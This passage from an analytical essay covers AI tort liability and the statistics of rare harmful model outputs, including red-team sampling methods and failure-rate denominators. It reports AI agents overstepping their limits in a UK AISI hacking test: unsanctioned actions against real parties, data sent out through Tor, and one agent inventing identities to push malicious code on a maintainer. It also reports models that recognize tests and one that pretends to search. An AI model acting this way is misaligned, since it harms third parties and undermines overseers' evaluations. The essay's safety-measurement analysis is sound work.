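The argument is strongest when a more transparent system could have done the same job. A hospital might well be able to schedule operations with written rules. But a decision tree seems unlikely to be able to answer any home-repair question a user types, so a developer may have to choose between an opaque chatbot and none. The developer can fairly bear some responsibility for choosing to release the chatbot, but that doesn't show that the release was careless.

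Abungu's proposed reform mainly concerns duty, which an American judge decides before the jury considers breach. Courts in some states, such as New York, look closely at the facts of the case when deciding duty. Abungu imagines a hospital agent that wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that the scheduling error arose from an unforeseeable interaction between its software and the hospital's data, and a judge might dismiss the case before any jury heard it. Under Abungu's proposal, judges deciding duty would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it was caused by an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment (pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend) or malfunction. The patient's family would then get past the duty stage without showing that anyone could have predicted the particular error.

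The developer could still win later, because Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause much as they are. Juries would examine the facts, and a developer could show that it tested its agent carefully or that the injury was too remote. The proposal covers only personal injury and only agents that act with little or no supervision, so it would not directly apply to a chatbot that only answers questions about light fittings.

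Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch accept a similar level of generality, according to Abungu. For proximate cause, Weil suggests holding developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Herbosch thinks it should be enough that a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm. He concludes that negligence law needs some refinements, but no complete overhaul, to deal with unpredictable AI.

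In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that people understand one another partly because they share bodies and experiences, and that they wrongly extend this understanding to AI because it talks like them. For example, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. A human driver would have known that people do this, but the car's software had not learned it. Rane concludes that courts shouldn't expect ordinary people to foresee such behavior. Courts should instead ask whether the creators tested the system on a representative sample of its real uses, whether they suppressed unwelcome results, and whether outsiders could check the data. Rane would have courts presume that AI behaves unpredictably, or is "foreseeably unforeseeable", and let creators rebut this with evidence about their own system.

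The Uber example also leaves much room for argument. The software might have failed to recognize jaywalkers in general or, as Rane imagines, only red-headed ones. A company might have tested its car with hundreds of jaywalkers, none of them red-headed. A jury would then have to decide whether that sample was representative, and the omission would be hard to overlook after a red-headed pedestrian had died.

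Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, offers a qualified defense of negligence as the main form of liability for the large, general-purpose models behind most chatbots. Negligence is flexible enough for systems that do many different jobs, and it lets courts consider benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. But Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

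Ramakrishnan also worries that liability discourages developers from investigating risks and publishing what they find. An internal test that reveals a danger can become the plaintiff's best evidence that the developer knew about it. This is a problem for Rane, who wants companies to investigate and disclose more. Rane would reward openness by letting a creator rebut the presumption against it if it has published thorough tests, but not if it has kept them secret. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change in liability rules would be enough and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

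### Whether broad categories reduce hindsight bias

Abungu's broad category should make hindsight bias almost irrelevant to duty. A judge asked whether a malfunctioning hospital agent might injure a patient would say yes before or after the accident, so learning that the patient died can't change the answer. If the judge instead considers one particular scheduling error, he has to estimate the chance of an event he knows has happened, which Fischhoff's students did badly. Hindsight bias would then favor the patient's family while the narrow description would favor the developer, and these errors won't necessarily cancel out.

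However, more cases would then reach a jury, and hindsight could still bias the jurors' decisions about breach. Abungu thinks juries give both sides a fair chance on that question, but bases this mainly on the legal rules. If jurors judged AI developers as Kamin and Rachlinski's students judged the city that had no bridge operator, 40 extra trials would end in about 23 findings of breach, compared with about 10 if the jurors could judge without hindsight. These figures only illustrate the possible size of the effect, since the experiment was about a flood and didn't compare broad and narrow descriptions of the harm. Some of the 40 plaintiffs would deserve to win, though, and under the narrow approach they would never have had a trial.

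Broad categories could even make hindsight worse at the breach stage if jurors describe the risk broadly and the precaution narrowly. Suppose the chatbot company had a list of 500 known problems that together caused its $500 million in expected annual losses, an average of $1 million each, and that each would have cost $2 million a year to control. Unless it could tell which problems were more dangerous than average, the company was right under the Hand formula to leave them alone. After the man's fall, his lawyer can say that dangerous advice was certain (a statement about the whole list) and that the company could have prevented it for $2 million (a statement about one entry). Compared with a $5 million injury, the precaution looks cheap. But the company would have had to spend $1 billion a year on all 500 problems to be sure of including the one that hurt him.

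Jurors can avoid this mistake by using the same description of the risk on both sides of the formula. If the risk is dangerous advice in general, the cost must cover every precaution needed to reduce it. If the risk is bad advice about wall switches, the jury must use the smaller probability of that problem before the accident. Researchers could test whether this helps by giving mock jurors a broad or a narrow description and telling only half of each group about the injury. If learning of the injury raised findings of breach more in the group with the broad description, hindsight bias would be acting through that description and would be stronger as a result.

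Ramakrishnan's proposal leaves jurors especially exposed to hindsight bias, because the plaintiff could go to trial with little evidence of breach beyond the bad output. Rane's questions about testing are safer in one respect, since a company can answer many of them from records made before the accident. But Rane also suggests that courts should presume an AI system should not have replaced human judgment at all where unpredictable behavior could cause serious harm. Jurors who have just heard about a broken hip may struggle to believe that giving advice on light fittings was ever a low-risk use.

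Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the jury would not have to decide whether there was a breach. The chatbot company would pay about $500 million a year for injuries, which would give it a financial reason to buy the $0.10 check and turn down the $2 electrician for every conversation. American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2024), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should stop requiring the activity to be uncommon, because this excludes common dangers such as hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas. A chatbot with a billion conversations a year is common, but a court would still have to decide whether a risk of 1 in 10 million per conversation makes it dangerous, and would probably do so after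 someone had been hurt.

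## Laboratory measurements of rare harmful outputs

The probability in the Hand formula must be one the chatbot company could have estimated before the man fell. The obvious way to estimate it is to test the chatbot before release and count the harmful answers. If harmful answers are rare, the count will usually be zero, so a zero doesn't show that the chatbot never gives them.

### How much a clean test proves

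Suppose the company draws m questions at random from those its users will really ask, and the chatbot answers all of them safely. If the per-query probability is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^m. Statisticians often treat a value of p as ruled out if it would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)^m = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is almost exactly e^(−mp), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so mp ≈ 3, or

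p ≈ 3/m.

Under the statistical rule of three, a chatbot that gives no harmful answers in 1,000 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000, or three million harmful answers in a billion conversations. It takes about three million tests without a harmful answer to rule out a risk of one in a million, and 30 million to rule out the careless chatbot's rate of 1 in 10 million. Even the careful chatbot, which fails once in 100 million conversations, would have a 26% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in those 30 million tests.

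Grading 30 million answers by hand would take 500,000 hours at a minute each, so developers usually have another model grade them. If that model misses half of the harmful answers, the upper limit doubles to 6/m. The rule also fails if the test questions differ from the ones users ask.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests take only one or a few answers to each question. Angell and colleagues measured how much this can miss. They gave five fairly small, safety-trained models 313 requests that a model ought to refuse, repeating each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. They also recorded each model's single answer to each request at a temperature of zero. A separate model graded every answer.

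| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one try per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to about 5 of the 313 requests. With 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to about 232 of them. For most of the requests, then, a refusal was very likely but not certain, and a developer who tried each request once would have seen no sign of this. The extra tries also revealed a difference in safety between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had looked equally safe after one try.

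The figures in the last column depend heavily on the grader. If it marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of the requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes, but the results for Olmo-3-7B suggest a limit on how often. If all its harmful answers were grading errors, the grader would be wrong about once in 50,000 answers. At that rate, errors would account for only about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. They could account for much more if the grader made many more mistakes on that model's answers.

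The requests also asked for something harmful, which the man's question did not. Angell and colleagues ran a smaller test with harmless questions, 20 that might lead a model to make up facts and 20 that might lead it to flatter the user. They chose leading questions because an ordinary one had a negligible chance of producing either fault. Their results therefore don't show how often a model gives dangerous answers to ordinary questions about light fittings.

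### Estimating a rare risk with fewer samples

Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation and still gives a poor estimate of a one-in-a-million risk. Angell and colleagues reduce the computation with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

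Suppose the real model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a bad answer and the altered model has a 1 in 10 chance. Bad answers are 1,000 times as common with the altered model, so each should count as a thousandth of one. In 500 samples from the altered model there will be about 50 bad answers, which count as 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the real model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none contained a bad answer.

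In general, if the real model gives answer x with probability p(x) and the altered model gives it with probability q(x), the estimate from k samples is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Angell and colleagues found that this matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The method works well only if the altered model gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the real one. If the altered model hardly ever gives one of those kinds, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the real model's parameters. The developer has these, but an injured person's expert would probably need a court order to get them unless the developer had published them.

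Estimates that needed less computation made it practical to test the effect of wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning the same. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, roughly 200,000 times higher. A typical rewording would change the risk less.

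### Forecasting from near misses

A query with a 1% chance of producing a bad answer will usually pass a single test, but a developer who can measure that chance, called the elicitation probability, can still detect the risk. Jones and colleagues use such measurements to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment is to produce a bad answer. They call the highest elicitation probability among n queries the worst-query risk.

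Their method relies on a regularity in the riskiest test queries. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the highest scores the logarithm of S often falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. For a deployment of n queries, they calculate the score that only one query in n should exceed, −(ln n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability.

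The first two rows of the table below come from the chatbot company's test of 1,000 electrical questions, and the rest come from the line. On a straight line of this kind, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies ln p by the same factor, here two-thirds.

| Share of questions | Chance of a bad answer is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Test |
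| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 26% | Forecast |

If the company had taken one answer to each of its 1,000 questions, it might well have seen no bad answers. Based on the forecast, it should still expect the first 100,000 questions to include one with about a 13% chance of a bad answer.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues worry most about underestimates, which give developers a false sense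 of security. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than that.

They also forecast the deployment-scale probability, which they call the aggregate risk. Forecasts from 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000 were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. The aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous, so a developer can't remove it just by fixing the few worst queries.

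Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This measure misses the many other ways a model can express the same harmful advice. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing the harmful information. They also tested a less hostile setting, in which a model worked under the varied instructions that businesses might give it and answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by only 5 percentage points on average.

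### When the test set misses a kind of question

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. The home-repair company would have to extend the line from perhaps 1,000 questions to a billion, and people would ask things its testers had not imagined.

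*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) suggests that this weakness is serious. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the same forecast to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, they forecast from 250 prompts to only 2,050 others, and the result was about 60 times too low. They chose that example because its error was large, though eight of the 40 sets of prompts they examined had larger underestimates.

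Schwarzer and Niekum identify several causes of the error. Random variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it. If the scores bend away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. A rare kind of question that is missing from the test set makes the forecast too low. For example, if one question in 100,000 involves an unusual wiring arrangement, a test of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of containing none of them, while a billion conversations will contain about 10,000. Fitting a line to the scores on other questions can't show how the chatbot handles these.

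Researchers have proposed training the model itself so that its failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's average squared error by factors of 14 and 60. This evidence is too new and too limited to establish what reasonable care requires, though a plaintiff might one day argue that a careful developer would train models this way.

### Forecasts for newer models

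Jones and colleagues tested models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which newer models replaced long ago, and Angell and colleagues tested models much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. The failure rates they found are weak evidence about a chatbot released in 2026. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated rare risks in ten models with published parameters and in two newer commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed as few as 200 answers and no access to the parameters, so an outside expert could do something similar. But for the commercial models they looked only for answers that ran on far too long. They also used artificial prompts and warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how common the fault is in real use.

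The most realistic forecasts come from a developer with access to its own users' conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replaces the old model's last reply in recent conversations with one from the new model. An automatic grader counts the bad replies, and after the release the company compares its forecast with what happened. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5.

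The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives a more cautious picture. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The method was more useful when a rate changed by at least half. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, compared with 7 using those prompts.

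Models are less likely to recognize a test when it uses real conversations. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model classified almost all of the conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a conventional test will make it look safer than it is.

Even this method can't detect the failures that matter most in the chatbot case. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the careless chatbot fails 50 times less often. A home-repair company would also need its own records, because Williams and colleagues excluded conversations that came through the interface other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A company launching its first chatbot would have no records, but it could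 use public conversations instead. When OpenAI did this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Predicting a failure rate without predicting the failure

A forecast like the one from 1,000 electrical questions can predict a class of failure but not the particular output. The company would expect some question in the next 100,000 to have about a 13% chance of a bad answer, but it wouldn't know which question, or which of the people asking it would get the bad answer.

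The forecast is good evidence that the company could foresee dangerous electrical advice, but much weaker evidence that it should have corrected its answer to this man's question. After the accident, though, jurors may treat a forecast that some answer would be dangerous as a warning about the answer he received.

Jurors may also assume that the company should have used whatever method the expert witness describes. Anyone could have asked a chatbot the same question thousands of times as soon as chatbots existed, and importance sampling is much older than language models. But a company that released its chatbot in 2024 could not have read Jones and colleagues' February 2025 paper or OpenAI's June 2026 account of its simulations beforehand.

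### Replaying the disputed question

Once the man has been hurt, everybody knows which question to test. If an expert asks the chatbot that question 10,000 times and gets three bad answers, the question's elicitation probability is probably between about 0.6 and 9 in 10,000. If none of the answers are bad, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000.

This helps show whether testing that question would have exposed the fault. If the chatbot gives the bad answer one time in ten, almost any serious test of the question would have found it. If it gives the bad answer one time in 100,000, the company could have asked the man's exact question 1,000 times and still had a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

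The replay has to use the same system that the man used. By the time of the trial, the company may have retired the model or changed the hidden instructions that guide its behavior. The chatbot may also have stored information from the man's earlier conversations. Unless the company kept copies of all this, the expert will be testing a different system from the one that answered the man.

Small differences of this kind can matter a lot. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own replies and compared the results with its behavior towards real users. Differences between the test setup and the live service were a major source of error in their forecasts, especially the least accurate ones. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. An outside expert would usually have less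 to work with than OpenAI, which had its own model and records.

The company might offer to remove chance from the replay by setting the temperature to zero. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, but often it doesn't. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test that asked a large model 1,000 times, at a temperature of zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

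The differences arise because a server processes users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens have almost the same score, that can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then change too. The man's answer could therefore have depended on how many other people were using the service at that moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and type of processors can also change the answers, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

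Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The change slowed the software. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a similar option to SGLang, a program that companies use to run language models. An operator who turns it on and keeps the right records can reproduce an answer exactly, but turning it on after an accident won't recover the conditions that produced the man's answer.

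An expert who only wants to know how often the chatbot goes wrong doesn't need to reproduce the exact answer. A single replay at a temperature of zero is poor evidence of that rate for either side. In the Feynman test, someone who had received one of the 8 unusual answers would have had a 99.2% chance of seeing the usual wording on the next try.

Even a perfect replay uses the man's question, which the company had no special reason to choose before the accident. Testing 100,000 electrical questions 1,000 times each would have required 100 million answers and might still have missed his exact wording. A fairer replay would also include questions written by electricians who know what the chatbot is for but haven't heard about the accident. If the chatbot often fails on those too, an ordinary test before release would probably have exposed the fault, but if it fails only on the man's wording,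 the company would have needed luck to find it.

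## Published failure rates and the transcripts people see

A replay estimates how often a chatbot goes wrong on one question. Records of real use could show how often it has gone wrong across all questions, but companies hold most of these records, and outsiders usually see only transcripts of failures. When a failure rate is published, readers need to know its denominator, the total number of uses counted. A missing or wrong denominator can make a system look far more dangerous or far safer than it is.

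### Users in distress and harmful answers

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, so the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

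The estimate doesn't show how many of these 1.2 million people in distress received a harmful answer. It also doesn't give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks. That total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to 62 million, if different people appeared each week.

OpenAI also tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automatic grader scored the model as meeting the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Taking 9% of 1.2 million therefore doesn't show that 108,000 people a week got a harmful answer. A reply can also fall short of the standard without being dangerous, and even clinicians who rated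 replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A plaintiff's lawyer could emphasize a similar test on psychosis and other severe symptoms, in which the previous version met the standard only 27% of the time. A jury might take this to mean that ChatGPT failed 73% of the vulnerable people who used it.

OpenAI estimated that the update had cut substandard replies in real self-harm conversations by 65%, but it didn't give the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

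Even the share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts is hard to measure, because such messages are so rare. Suppose 500 messages in a million contain these signs. A detector that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other messages will flag about 900, more than half by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so a later figure might not be comparable.

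A company can also mislead a jury by choosing too large a denominator. If 5 of the replies to those 500 messages are harmful, the company's lawyer could truthfully say that ChatGPT gives a harmful answer about suicide once in 200,000 messages, although it does so once in 100 messages that show suicidal signs. The second rate is more useful for deciding whether the company should have taken special care with these conversations, as long as the company could recognize them at the time.

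Injuries must be counted separately. Some of the more than a million people who show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT will hurt themselves whatever it tells them, so a count of deaths after these conversations would include deaths that the chatbot did not cause. Families who sue over a death must connect it to particular answers.

The figures are good evidence of foreseeability because they show that OpenAI expected many vulnerable people to use its product. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also admits that in "some cases" its safeguards had failed to block content they should have blocked. To estimate the P in the Hand formula, a court would still need to know how many cases there were, and out of how many conversations.

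### Denials that patients appealed

nH Predict is a program that predicts how much care an elderly patient will need after leaving hospital, based on records of six million other patients. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used nH Predict to cut off care and knew that it had a "90% error rate". UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that human reviewers made every decision and used the program only as a guide, as Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, report. The suit accuses the company of bad faith, but the figure could mislead a jury just as easily in a negligence case.

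The plaintiffs based the 90% on an allegation that internal appeals or federal administrative law judges reverse over 90% of denials. They alleged this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the 90% can only be a share of the denials that patients appealed.

The 0.2% is doubtful too, because the plaintiffs took it from a study of Affordable Care Act plans. UnitedHealth's patients had Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the public insurance for older Americans. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the right kind of plan, though it counts only requests for approval before treatment. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7%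 of the appealed denials.

For nursing facilities, the reversal rate is higher than the plaintiffs alleged. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined decisions by 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission, patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF Admission* (2026).

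None of these figures is the share of all denials that were wrong. The table applies each set of figures to 10,000 denials, on the assumption that every appeal reached the right result. The error rate would be lowest if every unappealed denial was correct, and highest if all of them were wrong.

| Figures | Appealed | Reversed | Never appealed | Possible share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
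| The 2023 complaint | 20 | 18 | 9,980 | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment, 2024 | 1,150 | 928 | 8,850 | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 1,800 | 1,710 | 8,200 | 17.1% to 99.1% |

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than the rate among appeals. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. The best way to find out is to examine denials chosen at random, as the auditor did by picking a chatbot conversation by its serial number. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* describes a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019. Expert reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

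This 13% can be true even if insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal. According to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and insurers reversed more than 80% of those, or at least 60 of every 1,000 denials. If 130 of every 1,000 denied requests met the rules, including those 60, then at most about 70 of the 925 unappealed denials were wrong, or about 8%. This estimate is rough because one week may not represent the year and some of the reversed denials may have followed the rules. The sample also covered many kinds of care and didn't test nH Predict.

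A reversal does not always mean the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents needed to justify the treatment. A reviewer who supplies the missing record and then calls the denial an error is judging it by information the insurer didn't have. Reviewers can also disagree or respond to a change in the patient's condition. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), one organization ruled in September 2023 that it was wrong to end Glennette Kell's nursing care, then upheld a new denial two weeks later.

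An error rate for denials also leaves out the requests the insurer approved. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests for approval before treatment in 2024, so even if 90% of those denials had been wrong, wrong denials would have made up less than 12% of its decisions on those requests.

The plaintiffs can fairly answer that a 95% reversal rate still points to a problem, because other appeals succeed less often. The same 19 insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been denied necessary care and that the denials nobody appealed were also a concern. That gives investigators a reason to sample the unappealed denials, but it doesn't show how many were wrong.

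People who repeat the alleged 90% error rate can leave out what it was based on. BenefitsPRO (2023) reported that it came from denials that patients had appealed. More than two years later, in a leading scientific journal, Killoran and Park mentioned the rate and the small share of patients who appeal, but not that the rate came from appeals.

### A cyber test with a known number of runs

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports both the failures and the total number of runs. AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

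The last column of the table gives the range of underlying rates that fit each result reasonably well. It uses the Wilson interval, a standard method that treats the runs as independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
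| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

One run can contain several actions, so the 15.6% from dividing the 19 actions by 122 is not the chance that a run goes wrong.

The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the table shows. For example, if the 122 runs were only as informative as 61 independent ones, the interval for all seven models would be 3.6% to 17.8%.

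AISI also published this set of runs because something had gone wrong in it. Its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and then searched all 122 runs. AISI has begun checking its earlier evaluations for similar behavior. If they contain little of it, the rate across all its tests will be well below 8.2%.

The rate for ordinary users could be lower still. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. OpenAI says AISI also hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

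News reports focused on the worst episode, in which a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American and The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* gave the number of runs, but The Next Web wrote that the worst case was "not the count but the conduct".

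This attack probably came from a single run, which would be 0.8% of runs, with an interval of about 0.1% to 4.5%. A reader who knew only about the attack could not have guessed that 112 runs contained no unsanctioned action. But in the 8.2% figure, a run with a minor breach counts the same as one with a sustained attempt to deceive somebody. For the Hand formula, the count helps estimate the probability of harm, and the details of the attack help show how serious the harm could be. The attack also makes it harder for any developer to claim after August 2026 that this kind of behavior was unforeseeable.

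### Collections of failures

Most accounts of AI failures leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described AISI's findings as part of "a growing string of disclosures". The list of incidents could be growing because the systems have become more dangerous, because people use them more, or because companies disclose more.

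The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, has the same limitation. Its entry on nH Predict includes a news report of the lawsuit. News outlets don't report on each patient who gets the right amount of care, so such a collection can't show how many decisions went well. Suppose a database lists 100 chatbot injuries one year and 200 the next, while conversations rise from one billion to four billion. If people report the same share of injuries in both years, the risk per conversation has halved.

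A short list can be just as misleading. A company might cite a database that lists only three injuries from its product, when hundreds of other injured users never connected their injury with the chatbot or never reported it. News coverage also favors strange or shocking failures over common ones, so the mix of failures in a database may not match the mix in real use.

Incident databases are still useful for showing that a failure was foreseeable. If one contained several reports of chatbots telling people to rely on a wall switch, the home-repair company would struggle to argue that it could not have anticipated such advice. The reports would have to predate the man's fall, and they wouldn't show how often his chatbot gave this advice.

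### The number of attempts behind an output

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and quoted outputs that closely matched its articles. OpenAI replied in a February 2024 court filing that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them and used deceptive prompts. The Times rejected OpenAI's accusation of hacking and said it had prompted the model with the opening words of its own articles.

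A persistent tester can find even a very unlikely output. If an output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on each try, 30,000 tries have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. A reader who sees only that output can't tell how many tries it took.

Knowing the number of attempts would not tell us how often ordinary users get copied articles, because the newspaper chose prompts meant to produce copying. But the outputs are still useful evidence even if it made many attempts. A model is extremely unlikely to produce several hundred words of a particular article by luck, so one long match is strong evidence that it retained the text from its training.

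The man with the broken hip asked an ordinary question once and, unlike a tester, wasn't looking for a failure, which his lawyer could fairly emphasize. But his was the one transcript out of a billion that reached the court, so an unlucky user's only try can be just as unrepresentative as a tester's best result.

### When only the company has the denominator

A plaintiff can reasonably object that he has only a transcript because the company has everything else. It would be unfair to reject his evidence for lacking a denominator he could not obtain. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that employees refused to give patients and doctors their nH Predict reports, calling the information proprietary. If so, this helps explain why the plaintiffs relied on appeals.

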